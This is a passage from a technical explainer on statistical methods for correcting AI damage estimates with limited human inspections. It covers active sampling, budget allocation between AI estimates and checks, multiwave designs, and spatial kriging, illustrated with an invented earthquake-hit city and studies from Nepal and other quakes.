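An agency could go on splitting strata until every building had its own probability of a check. Zrnic and Candès (2024) proposed a method of this kind in *Active Statistical Inference*, borrowing the idea from active learning, in which a model helps to choose the examples it learns from. Inspectors check an item with higher probability where the AI is more likely to be badly wrong, and the estimate compensates for the uneven sampling:

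estimated average = average, over all items, of [f + (Y − f) × ξ/π].

As before, f is the AI estimate and Y is the truth. The indicator ξ is 1 if inspectors check the item and 0 if they do not, so the error Y − f enters the calculation only for checked items. The probability that inspectors check the item, π, is fixed before the draw. Dividing by π gives each error an inverse-probability weight. An error at a building with a 1 in 50 chance of being checked counts 50 times, because it also represents, on average, 49 similar buildings that were not checked.

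The estimate is unbiased because ξ equals 1 in a fraction π of all draws, so ξ/π averages 1. The expression in brackets therefore averages f + Y − f = Y. If every item has the same π, the formula becomes the full correction from the previous section. The number of checks is random because the method makes a separate draw for each building. An agency that plans for 500 checks would typically make within about 22 of that number.

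The part of the variance that depends on the checking probabilities π is proportional to the sum of e²/π over all items, where e² is the AI's expected squared error on each item. As in the earlier argument for Neyman allocation, raising π slightly for one item reduces the sum by e²/π² per unit of probability, and the best plan makes this reduction equal for all items. The best π is therefore proportional to e, the square root of the expected squared error. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) identifies this as classical Neyman allocation. For a yes-or-no flag, the squared error is 1 if the flag is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the chance that the flag is wrong. A building whose flag is four times as likely to be wrong should be twice as likely to get a visit.

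These expected errors are unknown, so they have to be predicted. For quantities such as income, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past cases to predict how large the first model's errors will be. For yes-or-no questions, they treat an item as uncertain when the first model's own probability for it is close to one half.

### Savings in experiments

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on data with known answers, revealing each answer only when the method selected that item for labeling. For a range of budgets, they calculated how much smaller the budget could be while giving an equally narrow confidence interval.

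| Data | Quantity estimated | Labels saved compared with no AI | Labels saved compared with random checks and the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew survey after the 2020 US election | Approval of Joe Biden's political messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Same survey | Approval of Donald Trump's political messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| US Census Bureau survey, California, 2019 | Relation between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
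| Proteins with known structures | Link between a chemical modification and disordered structure | over 75% | 20–25% |

In the election survey, most of the reduction in labels came from using the AI's predictions. For Biden's approval, combining the predictions with random checks cut the number of labels needed to about 20% of the original, and choosing which respondents to check cut it to 15%. The choice of items mattered more for age and income, where errors probably vary much more from person to person.

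The models for the survey and census data had learned from the half of the data left out of the analysis. A relief agency has no such answers on the first day. When Zrnic and Candès trained the election model on only ten answers, choosing respondents by the model's uncertainty did worse than choosing them at random. When they retrained the model after every 100 new answers, choosing by uncertainty needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than random choice.

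*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. GPT-4o labeled each text and then stated the probability that its label was right. As human labels came in, a small model learned to predict GPT-4o's errors from this stated confidence. The square root of the predicted squared error set the probability that the next text would get a human label. The estimate also included a tuning weight. The data were 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles. The table shows how much the method increased the value of 500 human labels, compared with using those labels alone.

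| Quantity estimated | Confidence-driven choice | Random choice with full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | +30% | −17% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | +319% | −8% |
| Link between words such as "proven" and agreement that global warming is serious | +103% | +14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% |

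In the best case, 500 human labels were worth about 2,100. In every task, the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels to reach the same precision. However, the comparison with random choice doesn't isolate the effect of how items are chosen, because only the confidence-driven method had a tuning weight. Full correction can be worse than ignoring the AI, as in the invented city. A tuning weight alone would have prevented the two losses in the table.

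GPT-4o's labels were unreliable when used without human labels. In the global warming task, the 90% confidence intervals computed from GPT-4o's labels alone missed the right answer in all 100 trials and pointed to the opposite conclusion, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more often on this task than on the others.

### When one error counts as 1,000 buildings

The weights that make the estimate unbiased can also make it very noisy. Suppose the AI is so confident about 50,000 buildings that each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a check, but 500 of them are destroyed. Inspectors visit about 50 of these buildings. In 61% of draws they find no destroyed building, and the estimated total is 500 too low. Each destroyed building they do find adds 1,000 to the total. The estimate is right on average, but this group alone contributes a standard error of about 707, nearly as large as the whole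 city's under Neyman allocation.

Overconfident models cause this problem, and the simplest version of active sampling makes it worse. For yes-or-no questions, Zrnic and Candès set the checking probability in proportion to the model's chance of error, instead of its square root. This takes too many checks away from the items the model is sure about. In the invented city, it would send 294 checks to flagged buildings and 206 to unflagged ones. With the full correction, the standard error would be 982, no better than with plain random checks. The square-root rule would send 115 and 385, for a standard error of 793. (The stratified estimate does better still, at 738, because it replaces the flags with the shares that inspectors actually find.)

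Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the two kinds of sampling:

π = (1 − τ) × uncertainty-based probability + τ × uniform probability,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Any τ above zero sets a minimum checking probability. With 500 checks, 100,000 buildings and τ = 0.5, every building has at least a 1 in 400 chance, so no single error can add more than 400 to the total. In the invented city, this mixture lowers the standard error from 982 to 809. An even mixture is also a fairly safe default, because every item keeps at least half its probability under either rule. The variance can then be at most about twice that of the better rule, and the standard error at most about 41% higher.

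Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to choose the mixture. They multiply powers of the two probabilities instead of adding them:

π proportional to (uncertainty-based probability)^(1 − ρ) × (uniform probability)^ρ,

scaled to fit the budget. A ρ of 0 gives pure active sampling and a ρ of 1 gives plain random checks. Halfway between, at ρ = 0.5, a rule proportional to the chance of error turns into the square-root rule, which may be one reason why this path did best of the three they compared.

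To choose ρ, they label a small set of items, use it to predict the AI's errors on the rest, and look for the ρ with the lowest predicted variance. Because these predictions may be wrong, they assume the worst case within a set margin of error, which makes the checks more random when there is little evidence about the AI's errors.

They tested this on the same election and census data, with 500 trials for each setting. When the model had little training data, active sampling gave less precise results than random checks, and the results varied much more between trials. The robust method was at least as precise as both. As the first labelled set grew and the error predictions improved, the robust method moved from nearly random checks towards active sampling.

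Li and colleagues also reused the GPT-4o labels and stated confidences from the experiments above. Sampling in proportion to stated doubt often gave wide intervals, because GPT-4o was often overconfident and some sampling probabilities became very small. The robust method was essentially never worse than either alternative. The confidence scores were therefore risky to use directly, but useful after a model was trained to relate them to actual errors.

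Robust sampling is guaranteed to be no worse than random checks only when the sample is large and the AI's errors are estimated well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen margin can push the plan too far in either direction. Ma and Candès avoid a fixed mixture by fitting a smooth curve that converts uncertainty into a checking probability. They tested it on chest X-rays from 19,596 cases, comparing how common enlarged hearts were in patients under and over 40. With 10% to 20% of the cases labeled, their estimates were about as precise as those from nearly three times as many labels without AI, and more precise than those from an even mixture of active and random sampling.

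### When inspectors find no errors

Results from a stratum with few checks can be misleading in a less obvious way. Suppose the agency makes 450 checks on flagged buildings and only 50 on unflagged ones. Each unflagged building has a 97.9% chance of being intact, so the chance that all 50 are intact and the agency finds no missed damage is 0.979⁵⁰, or about 34%.

The agency would then estimate that the AI missed nothing. The usual variance formula, which Olofsson and colleagues also recommend, multiplies the share of checked buildings found destroyed by one minus that share. When the share is zero, the product is zero, so the 94,150 unflagged buildings add nothing to the standard error. The agency would report about 3,000 destroyed buildings, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,730 to 3,270, although the true number is 5,000.

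A valid bound comes from asking how many buildings the AI could have missed without the inspectors noticing. If it missed a share p of the buildings in the stratum, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n, known as the "three divided by n" rule. For a two-sided 95% interval, the numerator is 3.7 instead of 3.

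| Checks of unflagged buildings, no missed building found | Exact upper bound | Three divided by n | Missed buildings still possible (exact bound) | Chance of this result in the invented city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 5,475 | 34% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2,779 | 12% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% | 935 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 282 | almost zero |

If 50 checks find no missed buildings, the agency can say that it confirmed about 3,000 destroyed buildings among the flagged ones, and that there may be up to about 5,500 more elsewhere. If the 50 checks find one missed building, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of finding one or none is 5%. This raises the bound to 9.1%, or about 8,600 buildings.

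The same gap can appear in active sampling. In the example with 50,000 supposedly safe buildings, about 50 visits that found no destroyed buildings would still be consistent with up to around 2,900 destroyed ones, although the weighted formula would show no uncertainty for that group. A minimum checking probability helps only if it produces enough checks. To show with 95% confidence that the AI missed fewer than 100 of the 94,150 unflagged buildings, inspectors would need to check about 2,800 of them at random and find every one intact. Even that result would apply only to the stratum as a whole, so any missed buildings could still all be in a single district.

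## Dividing the budget between uses, stages and tasks

In the invented city, the agency pays only for checks, sends out all its inspectors at once and needs a single total. Many budgets must also cover the AI estimates, checks used to train a better model, several rounds of inspections or several cities. In each case, the agency can find the best division by putting each additional dollar or visit where it would reduce the error most.

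### More AI estimates or more checks

Suppose clouds hide the city from satellites, so the agency has to photograph a random sample of buildings by drone. A photograph with an AI estimate costs $1 per building and a ground check costs $50, so the usual budget of 500 checks is $25,000. Photographing all 100,000 buildings would cost four times that budget.

If the AI assesses n buildings and inspectors check m of them, the variance of the estimated share is about

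A/n + C/m.

For the tuned correction, A is the part of the variance in the truth that the AI estimates explain (ρ² times the variance of Y), and C is the rest. If c₁ is the cost of an AI estimate and c₂ the cost of a check, an extra dollar spent on AI estimates lowers the variance by A/(c₁n²), and an extra dollar spent on checks lowers it by C/(c₂m²). The best division makes these two gains equal, which gives

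m/n = √(c₁/c₂) × √(C/A).

In the city, C/A is 0.72/0.28 ≈ 2.57, so the best ratio is √(2.57/50) ≈ 0.23, or one check for every 4.4 photographed buildings. The budget pays for about 2,030 photographs and 459 checks. The standard error is 900 buildings, compared with 975 if the agency spends everything on checks. If photographs cost more than about $4.10 each, the agency would do better without the drones.

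The best share of items to check is inversely proportional to the square root of the price of a check, so if a check cost 100 times as much, the share would fall only tenfold.

When a satellite image already covers the whole city, the AI can assess every building at almost no extra cost, so the term A/n falls almost to zero and the whole budget can go to checks. The rule matters when each AI estimate costs money, as it does with drone flights or long answers from a large language model.

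Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply the rule to the grading of AI answers. GPT-4.1 nano scored the answers to 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, stood in for human graders on 50 of them (5%). Their quick test for a bad division is whether the checks' share of the variance equals their share of the spending, as it does at the optimum. Here the checks took 44% of the money but caused about 90% of the variance, so there were too few of them. By the rule, the best share of answers to check was about 17%. By the same formula, checking the answers to 83 of 488 prompts would have cost no more and cut the variance by a quarter.

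The 5% share was chosen to save money, and it was enough to rank pairs of AI systems correctly at least 94% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout. An agency that needs a total rather than a ranking has less reason to accept such a low share. The best share also rises when one set of checks corrects the scores of several systems, because each prompt then needs a cheap score for every system. For five systems, the best share would be √5 times as high as for one, or about 38%.

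*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for full correction, with C as the AI's mean squared error and A as the variance of the truth minus that error. In the invented city, where full correction is no better than checks alone, A would be negative, so under this rule the agency should pay only for checks, however little the AI costs. With the more accurate AI from the earlier example (90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-alarm rate), the agency should check one photographed building in 14.

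Their second rule varies the checking rate from item to item, as in active sampling, but here the costs determine the total number of checks. Items whose expected error exceeds a threshold always go to the expensive rater.

They tested both rules on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1. A small Gemma model was the cheap rater, and the majority verdict of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash ratings was the expensive one. With settings borrowed from comparisons of other models, the item-by-item rule reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would need. The gains were smaller when they estimated the settings from 200 fully rated items. Those items still count towards the estimate, but they would use up two fifths of the relief agency's checks before it could apply the rule.

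In a question-answering test with human labels, varying the checking rate by item worked little better than the best fixed rate, because the cheap model's stated uncertainty hardly varied. The fixed rate did better than using the expensive rater alone in all the experiments, which makes it the safer choice for an agency that knows little about where its AI fails.

### Raters between the AI and the inspector

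Other raters can stand between the cheap estimate and the ground check. A larger AI model might compare several images of the same building, for example, at more cost than the first model but much less than a visit. If the first AI covers the whole city, the larger model assesses n of the buildings and inspectors check m of those, the variance is

variance of Y × [(R² − ρ²)/n + (1 − R²)/m].

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the truth and the first AI's estimates, and R² is the squared correlation between the truth and the two models' combined estimates. The square-root rule applies again, so the number of items at each level should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of the variance that level resolves to its cost.

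If the larger model costs $1 per building and raises the squared correlation from 0.28 to 0.60, the agency should pay for about 2,810 of its assessments and 444 ground checks. This means 56 fewer ground checks, but it lowers the standard error from 827 to 694. If the larger model raised the squared correlation only to 0.30, the best division would give a standard error of 835, slightly worse than the 827 without the larger model.

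A middle rater cannot replace human checks at the last level. In the grading experiment and the Chatbot Arena test, the expensive rater was itself an AI, so the methods gave unbiased estimates of GPT-5's or Gemini's ratings. If people would rate differently from those models, only human checks can measure the difference.

Using many raters can also increase error, because the agency has to estimate a weight for each one from the same few checks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate-Powered Inference*, measured this in simulations with about 150 checks on 4,500 items and between two and ten AI raters. The best rater detected 90% of real cases and cleared 95% of the others, the next ones were progressively worse, and the last guessed at random. The first few raters reduced the error, but as more were added, the noise in the weights outweighed the extra information. A penalty that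 shrinks unhelpful weights towards zero largely prevented this and gave the lowest errors with four or more raters. The results show how to combine several raters, but not how many to buy, because the simulations didn't include prices.

### Training the model or correcting it

The agency can also use checks to train a better model. It can't simply use the same 500 checks to train the model and then to measure its errors, because a model usually does better on the examples it has learned from. In the extreme case, the model memorizes all 500 and makes no errors on them, so the correction is zero and the agency reports the raw count with a standard error of zero.

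The simplest solution is to train on some of the checks and correct with the others, but then each check does only one job. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to use every check for both, called cross-prediction. With 500 checks and ten groups, it works as follows:

1. Divide the checks at random into ten groups of 50.
2. Train ten models, each on the 450 checks outside one group.
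3. Let each model assess the 50 buildings it has not seen, and record its errors.
4. Average the ten models' estimates for the rest of the city, and subtract the average of the 500 recorded errors.

For each model, the 50 buildings left out are a random sample that was not used to train it. Over many draws, its average error on them therefore equals its average error on the unchecked buildings. This is true of all ten models, so the combined estimate is unbiased. The recorded errors are not quite independent because the models share most of their training data, so the confidence intervals need a separate proof.

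Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction by estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and 319, 638 or 957 parcels of land labeled through field visits. Cross-prediction gave narrower confidence intervals than either the field labels alone or a model trained on one part of the labels and corrected with the other. The intervals also varied less between trials because the result did not depend on a single arbitrary split of the labels.

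Training ten models may be impractical when each one is a large neural network. Wang, Ye and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Using Large Language Models with Limited Human Data*, keep the single split and calculate where to make it. They assume that the variance of the model's errors falls with the number of training labels, s, along the curve a × s^(−α) + b, where b is the part that no amount of training removes. With n labels in total, the variance of the corrected average is then

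(a × s^(−α) + b) / (n − s).

More training lowers both the top and the bottom of this fraction. If b is zero, the best share for training is α/(1 + α), whatever the total number of labels. If b is above zero, the best share is lower and falls towards zero as the number of labels grows, because more training helps less and less while every extra label still improves the correction.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on about 120,000 wine reviews, using a language model to predict each critic's score from the text. The fitted curve had α = 0.21 and b = 1.98, which put the best share at 10.3% of 10,000 labels. In trials at steps of five percentage points, the best result came at about 10%. Training then correcting needed 45% to 66% fewer labels than averaging the human scores alone. Part of the gain came from training the model to make its errors consistent instead of small, because the correction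 completely removes a consistent error, even a large one such as scoring every wine three points too low. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the variance by 18% to 54%.

To fit the curve, they used a separate set of 10,000 labelled reviews. They estimate that about 1,000 would be enough, but that is still twice the relief agency's budget. The same formula also gives a break-even test that an agency can use instead. If it uses 100 of its 500 checks for training, only 400 remain for the correction, so the squared correlation has to rise from 0.28 to more than 1 − 0.72 × 0.8 ≈ 0.42 for the training to be worthwhile. With the same false-alarm rate, the AI would have to detect 78% of destroyed buildings instead of 60%. That is a lot to expect from training on 100 random checks, which would include about five destroyed buildings. Microsoft's damage-mapping platform avoids the problem by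 training on marks that analysts make on the images, which leaves all the ground checks for correction.

### Working in waves

The best allocation of checks depends on where the AI makes mistakes, which the agency learns only by checking. It can therefore send inspectors out in waves. A typical design starts with a broad pilot to estimate where the errors lie, concentrates a second round of checks there, and uses all the checks in the final estimate.

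This example uses the earlier version of the city in which 1,600 of the 2,000 destroyed buildings that the AI missed are among the 10,000 unflagged buildings next to flagged ones. The agency suspects such a pattern but has no figures for it. It starts by checking 50 flagged buildings, 50 of their unflagged neighbours and 50 of the other 84,150 buildings, which takes ten inspectors a day and a half. They typically find about 26 destroyed buildings in the first group and eight in the second. Only one in 210 buildings in the third group is destroyed, so there is a 79% chance that they find none there.

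If the agency then uses these results for Neyman allocation, the third group appears to have no variance and gets no more visits. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary destroyed building and one imaginary intact one to each group's results before allocating the second wave. The table compares the final numbers of checks.

| Plan | Flagged | Next to flagged | All others | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
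| Ideal, with the true shares known | 118 | 148 | 234 | 554 |
| Pilot results taken literally | 200 | 250 | 50 | 875 |
| Pilot results with the two imaginary buildings | 80 | 104 | 316 | 585 |

Taking the pilot's results at face value gives a worse estimate than using the tuned correction with a plain random sample (827). With the precaution, the two waves come close to the ideal, even though the pilot missed every destroyed building in the largest group.

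If an agency uses early results to decide where to make later visits and then simply pools the checks in each group, its estimate of the total can be too low on average. When the pilot finds no destroyed buildings in a group, few visits follow, so the zero keeps most of its weight in the pooled estimate. When the pilot happens to find one, many more visits follow and dilute that result.

The remedy is to make a separate estimate from each wave and combine them with weights set in advance, for example in proportion to the planned number of checks. When the second wave starts, every remaining building has a known chance of a visit. Weighting each checked building by the inverse of that chance gives an estimate that is right on average, whatever the pilot found. Combining such estimates with fixed weights keeps the result right on average. Planners can therefore use the pilot's findings to choose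 where inspectors go next, but not to set the weight of each wave.

Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this argument into a general method. They choose the first wave of checks uniformly at random. Before each later wave, they train a model on all the checks so far to predict the AI's errors, then use active sampling with a minimum chance of selection for every item. Because inspectors don't visit an item twice, the weights also account for the chance that it went unchecked in earlier waves. Kluger and Bates keep the pilot data and can return to items they passed over, whereas some earlier methods discarded the pilot data or made a final decision on each item in a fixed order. They also prove that the confidence intervals are valid in large samples, even though the waves depend on one another.

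In five experiments with 1,000 to 5,000 checks, a uniform sample with the same kind of correction would have needed up to about 1.8 times as many checks to match the adaptive design. Using six waves instead of two helped modestly in some experiments, and using 26 gave no further improvement. The 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. However, four of the experiments estimated regression coefficients and one estimated a quantile of tree cover, for which a few unusual items can matter a great deal. None estimated a simple total. Inspectors also checked at least 10% of the items in each experiment, compared with 0.5% in the invented city.

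The simulations by Chen and colleagues used budgets closer to the agency's. With about 150 checks, most of the benefit came within four waves after the pilot, and the error began to grow when the pilot used half the checks or more. Adaptive waves helped only slightly when about 20% of the items were real cases but substantially when 10% were, because the later waves found over 40% more of the rare cases than uniform sampling did. An agency with five days and 500 checks could reasonably plan two or three waves. Inspectors must wait for results before each additional wave, and the evidence gives little reason to do that more than a few times.

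### Several cities, questions and totals

Suppose the agency has 1,000 checks for two cities of 100,000 buildings each. The first is the invented city. In the second, the earthquake destroyed only 1,000 buildings. The agency uses the same AI and the tuned correction in both.

Ye and colleagues call the variance that remains after the best use of the AI a task's "rectification difficulty". If a task has difficulty D, importance w and a cost of c per check, the sum of the weighted variances is lowest when the number of checks for each task is proportional to

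√(w × D / c).

This is Neyman allocation again, with tasks in place of strata. The importance weights can change the allocation completely, as the table shows for the two cities.

| What the agency minimizes | Checks, first city | Checks, second city | Standard error, first city | Standard error, second city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal division) | 500 | 500 | 827 (17% of the total) | 424 (42%) |
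| Squared error in buildings | 661 | 339 | 719 (14%) | 515 (51%) |
| Squared error in percent | 281 | 719 | 1,103 (22%) | 354 (35%) |

An agency that ships tents from a common store needs to limit the error in the number of buildings, so it should send more inspectors to the first city. If each city's mayor needs a figure whose error is small relative to that city's damage, most of the inspectors should go to the second. The agency has to choose between these aims itself, because the choice can't be made by formula.

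The difficulties are unknown at the start, but each check helps estimate them. When inspectors find that a building the AI called intact was destroyed, they improve the city's total and also learn that the AI is less reliable there than it seemed. Ye and colleagues' policy uses both kinds of information. It keeps a running estimate of each task's difficulty and adds a margin that is large when the task has had few checks. The next check goes to the task where it would reduce the error most, according to this cautious estimate. Like the two imaginary buildings in the pilot, the margin keeps a task from losing all further checks because its first few happened to agree with the AI.

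Ye and colleagues tested the learning policy on 68 survey tasks, with answers from over 2,000 Americans and from language models that imitated the same people. Dividing the checks equally gave an error 10% to 12% above that of the ideal division. The learning policy cut this gap to between 2% and 6%, with smaller gaps at larger budgets. It also did better than running a pilot and then committing to a fixed plan. Ye and colleagues calculate that a firm could move about 6% to 8% of its human-labelling budget to other work without losing precision.

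These gains are modest because equal division often wastes little. The difficulty in the first city is nearly four times that in the second, yet equal division raises the combined squared error in buildings by only about 10%. The square root reduces the effect of differences in difficulty, as it does for differences in cost. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, a more accurate AI lowered the error of every policy without changing which was best. The learning policy was worthwhile only when tasks differed greatly, and equal division was nearly ideal when they were about equally hard. When tasks differed in importance or cost, equal division was much further from the ideal, while the learning policy stayed about 4% from it. An agency that has no time for a learning policy can therefore get much of the benefit by allowing for importance and travel costs, which it knows before the first check.

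One visit can also serve several totals at once, such as the number of destroyed buildings and the cost of repairs. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters*, compare ways to plan for this. An agency could plan part of the sample for each total separately, or it could choose one allocation that minimizes a weighted sum of the variances. In the second case, each group of N items gets checks in proportion to

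N × √(a₁S₁² + a₂S₂²),

where S₁ and S₂ are the standard deviations of the two quantities within the group and a₁ and a₂ are their priorities. The priorities also have to put the two quantities on a common scale, or a variance in squared dollars will swamp one in buildings.

In simulations and with data from an HIV clinic, separate planning was more efficient than a traditional design that samples by outcome, and joint allocation usually did better still. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study of weight change in pregnancy that planned 75% of its record checks around childhood obesity and then the rest around asthma. They think this split was probably not optimal.

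## Correcting local estimates and maps

The methods so far correct a total but leave the map unchanged. As with the masonry and concrete halves of the invented city, a total can be correct while local figures are wrong, because errors in different places can cancel. Suppose one of the city's districts has 20 destroyed buildings among its 2,000, another has 400, and the AI has its usual error rates in both. It flags about 71 buildings in the first district and 288 in the second. Spreading the citywide correction of 850 evenly subtracts 17 buildings from each district, which leaves 54 and 271. The first figure is nearly three times the true number and the second is a third too low, even if the errors of all 50 districts add up to zero.

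Loos, Lallemant and colleagues (2020), in *G-DIF*, found the same pattern in data from Nepal's 2015 earthquake. They built an engineering forecast, which estimates damage from the strength of the shaking and the number and type of buildings. On a damage scale from 1 to 5, its average error was only 0.056 of a grade over 11 districts, but 0.904 in one of them, Makawanpur.

A district's own checks are usually too few to fix this. After a day and a half, the agency's ten inspectors have made 150 checks, or three per district. In a district where 5% of buildings are destroyed, there is an 86% chance that all three checked buildings are standing, which gives an estimate of zero. If one of the three is destroyed, the estimate is 667 buildings, when the true number is 100. The standard error is 252 buildings, and the tuned correction lowers it only to about 214. Lowering it to 25 would take about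 200 checks in every district, or 10,000 in the city. The agency therefore has to use checks made elsewhere, assuming either that nearby places have similar errors or that districts have something in common.

### Regression kriging

Loos and colleagues take the first route. Their framework, G-DIF, uses regression kriging, which predicts a map from cheap data and then adjusts it towards the errors found at nearby surveyed places. It treats the true damage Z at a place s as the sum of a broad trend and a local remainder:

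Z(s) = m(s) + ε(s).

The trend comes from maps that cover the whole area, such as shaking intensity, an engineering forecast or a radar map of changes on the ground. An AI damage map could be another. A regression fits them to the damage found in the surveyed cells:

m(s) = β₀ + β₁X₁(s) + … + βₚXₚ(s),

where each X is the value of one map at that place. The regression converts the maps' different units into damage grades and gives little weight to a map that adds nothing. In Nepal, the coefficient for elevation came out close to zero.

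The remainder ε is known only in surveyed cells, where it is the damage found minus the trend. To spread it to other cells, the analyst measures how quickly it changes with distance. The semivariance at distance h is half the average squared difference between remainders that far apart:

γ(h) = ½ × average of [ε(s) − ε(s + h)]².

Plotted against distance, this gives a curve called a variogram. In Nepal, the fitted curve corresponded to a covariance of

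C(h) = b × e^(−h/r), with b = 0.83 and r = 9.4 km.

The correlation between two remainders is then 81% at 2 km, 37% at 9.4 km and 5% at 28 km.

The estimated remainder in an unsurveyed cell is a weighted average of the surveyed ones, λ₁ε₁ + λ₂ε₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1 and make the expected squared error as small as possible. With two surveyed cells, A and B, the weight of A is

λ_A = ½ + [C(distance to A) − C(distance to B)] / (2 × [C(0) − C(distance from A to B)]).

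Suppose an unsurveyed cell lies between them, 2 km from A and 10 km from B. With the Nepal values, A gets a weight of 0.82 and B gets 0.18. The trend predicted grade 3.0 at A, where inspectors found 4.0, and 3.4 at B, where they found 3.0, so the remainders are +1.0 and −0.4. If the trend predicts 3.2 for the unsurveyed cell, the final estimate is

3.2 + 0.82 × 1.0 − 0.18 × 0.4 ≈ 3.95.

The method also gives a variance for every cell, which is the sum of the trend's variance and the remainder's. In this example, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.53 grades. For a cell 100 km from both A and B, the weights would be one half each and the standard deviation would be 1.17. Loos and colleagues suggest sending the next inspectors where the variance is high. The remainder's variance depends on where inspectors have been, and the damage they found affects it only through the single curve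 fitted to the whole region, so it would not identify a neighbourhood where the AI is unusually erratic.

These numbers assume that the surveyed cells cover the full range of damage, that the maps relate to damage in the same way everywhere, that the correlation between remainders depends only on distance, and that the surveys are exact. Neighbouring buildings suffer similar damage partly because they shook equally hard and partly because they share builders, materials or soil. Only the second effect belongs in the remainder. *Phase Transitions in Collective Damage of Civil Structures under Natural Hazards* (2026) separates the two in data from Japan's 2024 Noto earthquake. It estimates each building's chance of destruction with a model trained without that building, subtracts this chance from the actual outcome, and measures the correlation again.

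### The test in Nepal

Nepal's government eventually had engineers grade all 751,799 buildings in the 11 mostly rural districts, so Loos and colleagues could give G-DIF a small sample of the grades and test its map against the rest. They divided the area into 80,200 cells about 290 metres wide and drew 100 at random, containing 1,056 buildings. Using the grades from these cells, G-DIF predicted the average grade in the other cells with a mean squared error of 0.853, compared with 1.62 for the engineering forecast. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.92 grades instead of 1.27. G-DIF was more accurate than the forecast in nine of the 11 districts, and in Makawanpur it reduced the average error from 0.904 to 0.038.

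They then repeated the exercise with 1,000 random samples of each size. With samples of only 50 cells, G-DIF had a lower mean squared error than the forecast 99.7% of the time.

For the region as a whole, G-DIF could do worse than the forecast. Even with 500 surveyed cells, its average error was larger in 14% of the samples. A rough calculation shows why. If the errors were independent, 100 random cells would leave the regional average uncertain by about 0.92/√100 ≈ 0.09 grades, which is more than the forecast's average error of 0.056. Nobody could have known in advance that the forecast's average error would be so small, just as nobody could have known the size of the AI's bias in the invented city. Still, Loos and colleagues accept that a forecast may be good enough for a large region, or where few cells have been surveyed.

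The forecast was also a fairly weak baseline. It relied on district-level data about building types, and after Loos and colleagues converted it to the survey's scale, it could predict only grades 1, 3 and 4.

An agency that needs both a total and a map can calculate them separately. Shirota (2026) notes in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* that when every item's chance of being checked is known, the weighted correction of a total is unbiased no matter how strongly errors cluster in space. The agency can take the total from that correction and the pattern from the kriged map, then scale the map to match the total. Shirota also shows that a correction that gets an average right may still get a relationship wrong, such as how damage changes with elevation.

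### Four earthquakes

Loos, Levitt and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of damage data integration*, repeated the test on four earthquakes for which nearly complete field surveys exist. For each earthquake, they drew 1,000 random samples of 100 cells or buildings, and another 1,000 of the size they thought inspectors could survey in about a week.

| Earthquake | Damage measure | Size of the dataset | One week's survey |
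|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 2010 | Share of buildings collapsed in a cell | 2,353 cells | 50 cells (about 7,250 buildings) |
| New Zealand, 2011 | Repair cost relative to a building's value | 58,426 buildings | 3,000 buildings |
| Nepal, 2015 | Average damage grade in a cell | 28,190 cells | 500 cells (about 5,000 buildings) |
| Italy, 2016 | Damage grade of a building | 660 buildings | 60 buildings |

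G-DIF had a lower mean squared error than the engineering forecast in all four places and at both sample sizes. It also had a lower error than the damage grades people had assigned from satellite or aerial images, where those existed. The margin was smallest in Italy, where G-DIF's error for a few samples was close to that of the image-based grades.

The comparison also included a much simpler estimate, which assigned the average surveyed damage to every cell or building. By this measure, it did worse than G-DIF but better than every uncorrected forecast and image reading. The uncorrected maps did worse despite their local detail because they had the overall level of damage wrong.

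In the invented city too, assigning every building a 5% chance of destruction would give a slightly lower mean squared error than the AI's flags. But a search team can use the flags to decide where to look, and can't use a uniform 5% estimate that way, so mean squared error is the wrong measure for that job. The comparison also put some of the forecasts at a disadvantage. In New Zealand, the forecast predicted the chance of collapse while the survey recorded repair costs, and Loos and colleagues say this mismatch probably overstated the forecast's error.

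Shaking intensity alone was a reasonable basis for the trend in every country, and adding damage data from satellites or aircraft improved the fit in each. The size of the improvement depended on the kind of damage. In New Zealand, the radar map detected liquefied ground, which the forecast had left out. In rural Nepal, where trees could hide the houses, the radar map did about as well as the forecast.

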